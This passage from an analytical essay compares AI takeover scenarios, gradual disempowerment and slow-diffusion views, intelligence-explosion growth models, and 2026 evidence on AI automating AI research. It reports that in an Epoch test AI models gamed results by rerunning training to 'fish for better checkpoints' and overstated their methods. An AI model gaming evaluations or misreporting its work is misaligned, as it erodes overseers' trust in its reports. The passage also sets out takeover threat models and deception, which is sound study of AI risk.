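| **Who could have noticed** | The company's safety researchers, who do notice, then the committee and the public | The company's safety staff, officials, and rival AIs that accuse U3 | Programmers and AI monitors who check code in the laboratory |
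| **What physical means the AI has** | At first, people who take its advice; later, robot factories and weapons | Hired laboratory workers, criminal groups and cults; very few robots | At first only computers, including those that run customers' AIs |

Clymer's scenario is the clearest case of early takeover. In late 2025, OpenEye releases an AI that can replace a fifth of knowledge workers, which is roughly the point where Davidson's three-year takeoff begins. Within a few months, people have lost control. An assistant that could replace nearly all knowledge workers goes on sale soon afterwards, but only 5 percent of employees at the big software companies lose their jobs in its first month. Humans still outnumber robots by a million to one the following August.

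Ngo starts from a world that AI has already changed a great deal. His account is compatible with the years of rapid growth that Christiano describes, because a company could lose control of its newest system at the end of a long boom as easily as before one. Outsiders may not see the last step if the system is deployed inside the company, but the economy could have changed a little or a lot by then.

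In the two full stories, some people notice what is happening but can't prove it. An OpenEye whistleblower's claims make the front page months before the company loses control, but some readers take them for a conspiracy theory. When rival AIs warn officials about U3, the officials point out that companies trailing OpenEye have a strong incentive to call it reckless. This seems to me a quite realistic picture of how people respond to ambiguous warnings during a race, and it suggests that better evidence might help more than wider publicity.

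The weakest part of Clymer's scenario is his account of how the AI gets physical work done. After killing 97 percent of the population, the AI relies on the survivors for nearly all manual work until robots outnumber human labourers in 2031. One reader objected that the remaining 3 percent could not keep the necessary industries running. Clymer himself warns that his guesses about this stage are "probably wildly off".

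### People who use AI to seize power

An AI company's leaders might take control before their AI could. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people who use AI to seize power may succeed sooner than an AI acting alone would.

A chief executive or a president already has powers that a rogue AI would have to acquire. They can legally command the computers, give orders to staff and sign contracts, and they don't need to hide the AI from its owners. They usually don't have enough people willing to go along with a coup, but obedient AIs could make up for the shortage. An AI that was a good enough programmer, analyst and administrator might therefore make a coup possible, even if it could never have defeated its makers by itself.

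The possibility comes up in "Tempted by Power", a chapter of the slowdown ending. Some executives and officials think about making the AIs secretly loyal to themselves. They hold back because their allies or the AIs might betray them. The safety work also makes this harder, since researchers who can read an AI's reasoning well enough to find harmful aims can also find hidden loyalties. The committee then lets all its members see one another's conversations with the AIs.

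Such a coup would not be an AI takeover as defined here, because a very few humans would still be in control. But it could happen before an AI takeover, and with less capable AI. Solving misalignment would not prevent it, and would even remove one of the plotters' worries, that the AIs might turn on them.

### Does the detail make the story more convincing than it should be?

Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true but often easier to believe. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations was. The second group gave a higher probability, even though its scenario included the suspension that the first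 group was asked about.

If a story needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps. A reader who finds each step plausible may come away thinking the whole story is much more likely than it is.

Lifland agrees that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that working through a specific case is valuable even if that case is unlikely. The AI 2027 authors compare their work to the American military's war games about Taiwan. Writing out each month forced them to answer questions they could otherwise have skipped, and lets others check the answers later. They also point to Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, in which he got many things wrong but correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping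 controls on chip exports more than a year before ChatGPT.

This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but not a reason for readers to think a takeover is more likely after reading one. A better argument for raising the estimate is that many of the steps have substitutes. For example, a company could lose control of Agent-2's successor even if China didn't steal Agent-2 in February. The chance that some takeover begins inside some company is therefore higher than the chance of this particular story. But people could also interrupt a takeover in many ways, and a list of plausible routes can't show whether takeover or interruption is more likely.

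AI 2027 is detailed enough to expose assumptions that a vaguer argument would hide. One is that the systems built by its fictional company, OpenBrain, reason in a form that people cannot read from Agent-3 onwards. AI 2027 expected this change to be worthwhile by April 2027. It says that if the AIs that first automate research still reason in mostly honest English, people will find misalignment much easier to notice, and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

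## The views that control is lost gradually, or not at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the future even if no AI hid its aims from its builders the way Sable, U3 and Agent-4 do. Each AI could do roughly what its owner asked. People would lose control through economic integration itself, as owners replaced them, one decision at a time, with something cheaper and better. An economic boom would probably come first, as Christiano expects, but most people would take it as a sign that things were going well.

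Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject the idea of a sudden takeover, but for a nearly opposite reason. They expect AI to spread over decades and institutions to keep control of it throughout.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the more important reason, though a less visible one, is that neither can run without people. Workers have received about 60 percent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of that output. Firms supply coffee because people want coffee and have wages to spend on it. If AI does most of the work, most of those wages disappear, and firms lose much of their reason to supply the coffee.

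Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given even autocrats a reason to build schools. Soldiers can also refuse orders. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and a government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would depend on its citizens even less. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can probably survive when a state depends somewhat less on its citizens, though Norway still needs Norwegians to work and to staff its army.

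The argument about culture is looser. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AIs wrote, spread and read most of what circulated, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harmed.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one of these systems could be used to repair another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can buy things again, but the state becomes harder for them to control, because they now depend on it for income and it no longer depends on their taxes. AI companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising.

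In the milder outcome, people get richer while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks towards zero. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities in a very wealthy economy. Making each AI obey its owner would not prevent either outcome, because the owners' incentives cause the problem.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a more violent ending in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She distinguishes *decisive* risk, in which a superintelligence causes one abrupt catastrophe, from *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. In her example of accumulative risk, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake evidence has made public debate almost impossible, and household devices are easy to hack.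 A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, nobody knows which news to believe, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. This would not be an AI takeover as defined here, because people lose control of the future without any AI gaining it.

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a quieter version. It starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. For instance, a police force can use AI to reduce reported crime, and the AI may suppress complaints because that works better than preventing crime. People notice and choose a better measure, which helps for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for anyone to correct without more AI, which also pursues something measurable. Christiano expected that popular reform movements would be badly directed and that any state that slowed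 down would fall behind economically and militarily. He thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

He also thought that if takeoff were fast enough, the same basic problems would arise inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. So gradual loss of control and the company takeovers in *AI 2027* may share some causes.

### Would people let it happen?

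Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these scenarios leave out most of what people would do in response. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the feedback in Kasirzadeh's account and in that of Kulveit and colleagues takes "exclusively the form of positive feedback", meaning that each change makes the next one worse. In both accounts, he says, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, and AI spreads in much the same way everywhere. He calls this technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow.

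People have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. People also act on what they expect. If enough depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička thinks expectations about superintelligence could also affect whether it arrives, but they might prevent it, because frightened people might stop the technology. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden political break that is caused by the expected approach of superintelligence and is strong enough to redirect AI development. This adds another possible order of events, in which society changes abruptly before AI has either taken over or transformed the economy.

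Jedlička's word "exclusively" is too strong. Kasirzadeh draws her accumulating risk as a zigzag, with local recoveries, and accepts that negative feedback can contain a crisis up to some threshold. Her scenario includes riots and wars, so its population is hardly passive. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and organise. They discuss strikes and revolutions and give a section to checks and balances, but conclude that opposition might well fail. Jedlička notices one of their reasons for this, that automated security forces could put down a revolt, but thinks they treat conflict as a side issue.

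I think his criticism works better as a point about timing. Automated police can stop a revolt only once they exist. Until then soldiers, officials and workers can still refuse to cooperate, and neither paper fully explains why they would wait. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this with a simplified model in which wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. People might be fairly content in the years when a strike would work best. But the model describes wages in general, and people whose occupations were automated first would be angry much sooner.

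Jedlička's historical examples support his argument less strongly than he needs. He concedes that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and the machines spread anyway. He also cites the "gauge war" between British railways, which Parliament settled in 1846. Politics decided the width of the track there, but Britain would have built railways regardless.

His point about differences between countries has a similar gap. The European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, and he is probably right that they won't all adopt AI in the same way. But this protects people only if a cautious country can stay cautious when others don't. Christiano expects competition to put cautious actors at a disadvantage, as do Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička treats arms races mainly as a source of conflict and doesn't explain how a cautious country would withstand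 one.

He acknowledges that much remains uncertain. Disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, a failed revolt could entrench whoever was in charge, and AIs might attempt a takeover whatever the public did. The critique gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show how many of the rougher paths would leave people in control. Conflict could even make things worse. In the second part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects AIs that seek influence to turn on people during a war or another crisis, when recovery is hardest.

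### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will affect the world the way other general-purpose technologies have, through a long chain of steps that people can influence. "Normal" does not mean unimportant, since they compare AI to electricity and the internet. In slides with the same title, Narayanan uses software as an example of these steps.

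| Step | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| **Method** | A large language model | Computing costs; researchers who crowd around the same ideas |
| **Product** | An AI code editor | Systems that do well on tests but fail in use |
| **Early adoption** | Individuals make simple apps with AI | People take time to change their habits |
| **Adaptation** | Extreme personalisation of software | Firms, professions and laws have to change |

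A sudden advance in the first row does not produce an equally sudden change in the last. Factories, for example, took a long time to benefit from electricity because their owners first had to learn to rearrange whole buildings around production lines.

Dangerous uses of AI develop even more slowly. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the illness. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improve by practising, but AlphaZero needed hours and the cars needed more than two decades, because a car's mistakes during practice can injure people.

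### Why they expect people to keep control

Slow economic change would not be much comfort if one AI could seize power anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by distinguishing capability from power. They accept that AI may keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they want to prevent it from gaining power. People who worry about superintelligence usually assume that a capable enough AI will gain power, so they try to give it safe goals.

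Narayanan and Kapoor draw on methods that engineers already use. An AI should have access only to what its task requires, automatic cut-outs should stop it when it crosses a limit, and people should be able to undo what it does. They don't want a person to approve every action, since the person would start approving without checking, or the firm would lose to a less careful rival. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about competition, but they expect firms that keep strict oversight to lose out, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many expensive mistakes to be good business. Both could be right at different times, with careful firms winning while AI is unreliable and careless ones winning later.

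An AI would also have to prove reliable on smaller tasks before people let it make important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone considered giving it a bigger job.

This works well against a clumsy AI, but a deceptive one would pay for the paperclips so that it would be given the bigger job. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and say that developers can examine an AI's internals and use other AIs to catch it. Those are real advantages, but they help only if detection improves at least as fast as concealment, and the essay doesn't measure either. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to be no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which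 would rule out one of Kokotajlo's routes to the point of no return.

They leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures. That is reasonable in an essay of this length, but it excludes the way Agent-5 gets its weapons in *AI 2027*.

### Could AI shorten the delay, or do without it?

Critics reply that diffusion is slow because integrating a new technology takes many hours of skilled work, which a capable AI could do itself. Suppose a hospital needs two years of engineering and one year of trials and approvals to adopt a new system. If AI does the engineering ten times as fast, adoption takes about fourteen months instead of three years. Even if AI does the engineering instantly, adoption still takes a year because of the trials and approvals.

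How much this matters depends on how much of the delay comes from engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of it comes instead from unwritten knowledge, experiments on real people, and institutions that are hard to reform. That seems right for hospitals, but it is much less convincing for an AI company that uses AI in its own research, where the engineers are on hand and few approvals are needed.

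The other reply is that a takeover may not need diffusion. An AI that gained control of its developer's computers would not have to wait for hospitals and other organizations to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipate this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they write that their economic case and their safety case rest on largely different arguments, so someone can accept one without the other. Their economic case is that better AI won't remove the barriers to diffusion. Their safety case is that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this doesn't look particularly hard.

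A reader who accepts only the economic case ends up with a view close to that of Kokotajlo, who thinks slow diffusion makes it more likely that a takeover comes before any boom.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think recursive self-improvement would change their conclusion, since an AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But they concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve it. This concession matters because the argument for takeover inside an AI company starts with recursive self-improvement.

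Kapoor and Narayanan have kept to their thesis in 2026. In June their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, still described AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". In February, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they and several co-authors proposed that developers measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind. An agent that gets a task right nine times in ten may look impressive on a test and still be useless for paying invoices. This lag supports their explanation for slow adoption, but it is weaker evidence about takeover, since an AI that could try many times, or run many copies, might not need to be reliable.

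A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that gradual impacts wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies, because the effects might be gradual only at first. Another critic, in *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, took Narayanan to be predicting in an interview that chief executives will hand most or all of their big decisions to AI. If that reading is fair, the future he predicts looks a lot like an early stage of gradual disempowerment, and the disagreement is about whether an executive who nearly always takes the AI's advice is still in charge.

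### Telling these views apart from early takeover

Slow adoption alone does not support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because Kokotajlo's argument also predicts it. How organisations treat their most capable systems would be more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor's view gains support if developers keep catching deceptive AIs in minor jobs as the AIs improve. It loses support if firms rush AI into consequential work before it has proved reliable, or if AI turns out to be far better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

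Evidence for gradual loss would take longer to collect. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision. If these rose for years without any AI seizing power, while elections and strikes had less and less effect, that would fit their account better than it would fit an early takeover. If they rose and voters could still reverse an unpopular use of AI, Jedlička's doubts would look justified. If a developer permanently lost control of a powerful AI while these figures were still low, that would be strong evidence for early takeover, though it might come too late to act on.

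## How far can AI research speed up without the wider economy?

Hospitals may take years to adopt a new AI system, but the company that built it can use it for research the same day. If that research could take AI from roughly human ability to superintelligence on the computers the company already has, a takeover could come before the economy had changed much. If the research also needs far more chips, somebody has to build the factories and power stations and earn the money to pay for them, which the rest of the world will see.

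The scenarios set inside AI companies depend on how far AI research can speed up without the wider economy. Byrnes's argument does not, because he thinks a new algorithm would reach superintelligence without any feedback loop.

Existing computers could support a great deal of research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Davidson and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, consider an AI that matches expert AI researchers and costs about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that one leading developer's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The speedup would depend on how much progress all that extra thinking produced.

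### The feedback model

Economists have a standard model of how research effort turns into better technology. Davidson, Daniel Eth and colleagues at Forethought apply it to AI software:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. R is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much additional effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same team can achieve.

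When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A also doubles the research effort, so R rises in step with A. Replacing R with A gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Progress therefore speeds up only if r = λ/β is greater than 1. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* expresses this condition as whether doubling the research effort, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms.

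Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length of each doubling compared with the last** | 1.15 times | the same | 0.87 times |
| **Length of the sixth doubling** | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| **Time for A to rise 32-fold** | 40 months | 30 months | 23 months |
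| **Time for A to rise about 1,000-fold** | 10 years | 5 years | just under 3 years |

At r = 1.2 the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time:

6 ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 46 months

No software can be infinitely efficient, so month 46 is only the point at which the model stops making sense. In reality, r would eventually have to fall below 1 as the software approached the most efficient that those chips could run.

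The value of r shows whether progress speeds up, but gives little indication of how fast it goes. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also uses a median r of 1.2, but with a β of about 0.25. Each doubling then takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and the 46 months in the example would become nearly 15 years.

Davidson and Houlden still expect very fast progress, because they think full automation would immediately make software improve about eight times as fast. They estimate that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, so it would start to double about every eleven days. If that pace held steady for a year, as it would with r at exactly 1, the company would make eight years' worth of software progress. They would count this as four years of overall AI progress, since they attribute about half of recent progress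 to software and the rest to chips. Much of the speed in their forecast therefore comes from the sudden arrival of so many automated researchers, with the feedback adding to it.

### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that AI does every part of the research. If a project takes ten weeks and one of those weeks is work that only a person can do, the project still takes a week even if AI does the rest instantly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this limit in a more detailed model, where better software gets more research out of each chip and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The speed of research then depends on how quickly that share shrinks as well as how efficient the software becomes.

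Some steps also take time however many researchers there are. A large training run can last three months or more. Developers could use part of each improvement to shorten training instead of making the AI smarter. Davidson and Houlden's results hardly changed when they added this to their model. Data may also limit progress. In programming and AI research, a system can try something, measure the result and learn from it, but in biology it may have to wait for an experiment on living cells.

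The single number A also doesn't show which kinds of ability are improving. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving scores on AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work requires. An AI might become very good at making training more efficient but remain mediocre at business or politics. There is some sign of this gap today. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of AI ability. An early takeover would require the loop to improve the specific abilities needed to take control, and the growth model cannot show that it would.

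### Estimates of r

No laboratory is staffed entirely by AIs, so estimates of r come from human research. Researchers count how many times software efficiency doubled with each doubling of research effort. Davidson and Houlden consider Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision, the field that teaches programs to recognise images, the best data. Training efficiency there doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then adjust this figure in several steps to fit a company whose AIs work on a fixed stock of chips.

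| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| **Starting figure from computer vision** | 1.4 |
| **More efficient training also produces more capable AI** | 2.8 |
| **Developers also improve models after the main training** | 4 |
| **The supply of chips for experiments stops growing** | 3 |
| **No bigger machines arrive, with easy improvements still to find on them** | 1.7 |
| **Improvements get harder to find by about 2030** | 1.2 |

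The estimate nearly triples along the way, then falls back close to where it began. Most of the steps are informed guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. For example, if more efficient training did not also make AI more capable, the other steps would give an r of about 0.6, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and think there is about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first.

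Newer estimates are somewhat higher. According to Chan and colleagues, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied three areas of AI research and found central estimates for r between 1.2 and 1.9, again with a lot of uncertainty. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

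In the example with a six-month first doubling and a β of 1, a tenfold speed-up takes about 42 months at a value of 1.2 and just under 12 months at 1.9. A government would have time to pass laws in the slower case but might not in the faster one. A general weakness of the historical data is that the number of researchers and the supply of chips grew together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress.

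How long the acceleration lasts depends on how much more efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes about 10^28 calculations. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 in thirty years of learning, so software could become 10,000 times as efficient just by matching the brain. They think software could go well beyond that, because people study for only part of the day, learn from mediocre teaching materials, and cannot copy what they know into someone else's head. In total, they allow for an improvement of 6 to 16 factors of ten. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, just under three factors of ten.

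Davidson and Houlden lower r steadily as software approaches this ceiling. On their median values, r falls to 1 after about seven doublings, which takes less than three months. Progress is still very fast at that point but has begun to slow. They estimate about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. They also give a roughly 20 percent chance to progress faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

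Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI, which still works alongside people, already improves research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Using engineers' reports about their own work, they estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point increase would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the 4 times needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

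This doesn't show that r is below 1, because r describes fully automated research, and people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9 percent has been rising and do not rule out that it will soon pass the threshold. But engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's earlier trial, experienced programmers took longer when they used AI tools.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

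AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If a million AI researchers shared the chips that a thousand people used before, each would have a thousandth as many as each person had. They might have brilliant ideas but spend nearly all their time waiting to test them.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the *elasticity of substitution*. At 0, every idea needs a fixed amount of testing and extra thinking is useless without more chips. Above 1, enough thinking can make up for almost any shortage of chips. Davidson and Houlden suppose that automation replaces each human researcher with 30 AIs that think 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much thinking. If thinking and experiments start out equally important, and the chips for experiments stay the same, research effort rises by very different amounts:

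| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in research effort from 900 times as much thinking |
|---|---|
| **2** | 240-fold |
| **1 (Davidson and Houlden's assumption)** | 30-fold |
| **2/3 (the exponent of −0.5 in Davidson's 2023 model)** | 3.7-fold |
| **0** | none |

(These figures don't allow for AIs that duplicate each other's work, which would reduce the gains in the first three rows.)

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research effort, like the fourfold limit in Davidson's 2023 model. The feedback loop of AI improving AI will then eventually die out, even if r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, starts well above 1.

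Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of how easily thinking can replace computing power in leading AI research. In their baseline model, it does so easily. When they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, the elasticity fell to about zero, meaning that thinking could barely replace computing power. They also had limited data on how much computing power companies use for research and what they pay their staff. The historical record therefore doesn't settle the matter, and the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

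AI research may often be able to speed up without more chips. Researchers already use very small models to predict how larger ones will behave, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these predictions. More efficient software also reduces the computing power that many experiments need, so a fixed set of chips can run more of them every month. Efficiency helps much less if an idea can only be tested in a training run that uses the whole data centre, because a company would probably use any gain to train a more capable system in a run of the same size.

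Davidson and Houlden point out that growing supplies of chips have not let companies run more of those very large experiments, because the largest systems grew just as fast. People have improved AI software anyway. This is a good reply, but bigger machines may have helped in another way, by giving researchers problems that nobody had worked on yet. Davidson and Houlden therefore cut their estimate of r from 3 to 1.7 for the case where the machines stop growing.

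Better researchers might also waste fewer experiments. The *AI 2027* team asked AI researchers how much their progress would slow if they had a tenth of their computing power, and they estimated about 40 percent. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, a researcher with a thousandth of the usual chips would still work at about a fifth of the usual speed, and a million such researchers would achieve a great deal. But nobody has tried to work with so few chips, and there may be too few to run any informative experiment.

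In August 2026, OpenAI accidentally produced some evidence of how scarce chips are when it restricted experiments with its Astra model for security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, the number of chips assigned to training work on models of that class fell by 59 percent in the following week, and work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips. A company that can find a new use for so many chips within a week probably has more experiments in mind than it can run. OpenAI expects computing power to become more important as other obstacles shrink.

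If chips turn out to be the limit, AI progress could still accelerate, but it would depend much more on the wider economy. AI companies earn money, buy more chips, run more and better AIs on them, and earn more money. 80,000 Hours considers this chip-based loop better supported than the software one. The acceleration would take perhaps five to twenty years instead of a few months, and it would need customers, chip factories and electricity throughout. Such a world would look much more like the one Christiano expects.

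In practice, a company's supply of chips would keep growing during a takeoff, because chips ordered a year earlier would still be arriving while its AIs did the research. Forethought estimates that the computing power used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the amount needed for a given result about threefold a year. The software loop could therefore run on a growing stock of chips, but for an early takeover it would have to finish with the hardware an ordinary economy could supply in the meantime.

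### What AI could do in research in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks its staff had given them without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

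These are real tasks from a leading AI company, which makes them more informative than most benchmarks. But researchers choose what to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed during the year, so some of the improvement may come from people learning which jobs suit an agent. Success rates also varied widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for inference (running finished models).

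The success rates can't be used to estimate r, because they don't measure how much OpenAI's software improved as a result. They do show how close AI is to doing all the research, which is where the model starts. AI is much closer than it was in March, but completing 46 percent of delegated tasks is much less than doing 46 percent of the research. People still chose the tasks, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgement. When discussing ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

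METR came closer to measuring the effect on progress itself. According to The Rundown AI, it found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. If so, AI has already sped up progress substantially. The finding doesn't determine r, however, because progress could stay at 1.9 times the old rate or keep accelerating. METR also had no comparison group working without AI, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most useful. Measurement may become harder still. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are "getting harder to measure".

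In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether AI could make a discovery from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published in a paper neither model had seen. In that method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

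GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Judged generously, it achieved 35 percent, but its method made training much slower. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their reports overstated how new and useful the methods were.

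Newer models had probably seen the paper in training, so their results could no longer show whether they would have had the idea themselves. They still failed to match the original result, so having good ideas was not the only difficulty. GPT-6 Astra did best, using a partial version of the published method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

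This is evidence against treating AI's research effort as proportional to its efficiency, at least for the models Epoch tested. If they cannot produce a useful new method, running a thousand times as many copies may mostly produce more failed experiments. Misleading reports also make more work for people, who have to check every result. But the test used a single discovery, and the two models that had not seen the answer were no longer the best available by the end of the year. The test cannot show how progress would respond to extra effort once AI could do the whole job.

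Estimating r directly would require figures that only the AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory, because existing rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside the companies or don't specify what to measure.

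## How quickly can an AI turn ability into physical power?

Even if AI research produced a superintelligence within months, it would begin as software on its developer's computers. To take over, it would need power over physical things or the people who run them. It could use existing systems, such as computer networks, weapons and government departments. It could persuade or pay people to act for it. Or it could invent new physical technology, such as machines that build other machines.

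These routes differ greatly in speed. Software can try thousands of things in an hour, whereas a new machine is useless until someone has built it and got it working. Much of the dispute about fast takeovers is therefore about invention, whose speed depends on laboratories and factories.

### Six conditions for a takeover within weeks

Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, breaks a fast catastrophe into six conditions:

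1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. The AI either has all the knowledge it needs or lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks knowledge, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns what it knows into control of something dangerous.
5. Its knowledge and control are together enough to cause a catastrophe.
6. It uses them for that purpose without delay.

Luuk thinks the third condition usually fails when the missing knowledge is about the physical world, because decisive experiments take months or years. The fourth fails if dangerous systems require approval from more than one person. But Luuk accepts that fast escalation is plausible through purely digital routes, because an AI can test an idea about software almost at once.

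"Quickly" here means within minutes to a couple of weeks, but an early takeover could be much slower than that. An AI that needed eight months of laboratory work would fail the third condition, but eight months is short compared with the years firms may take to put AI to work.

### What better guesses are worth

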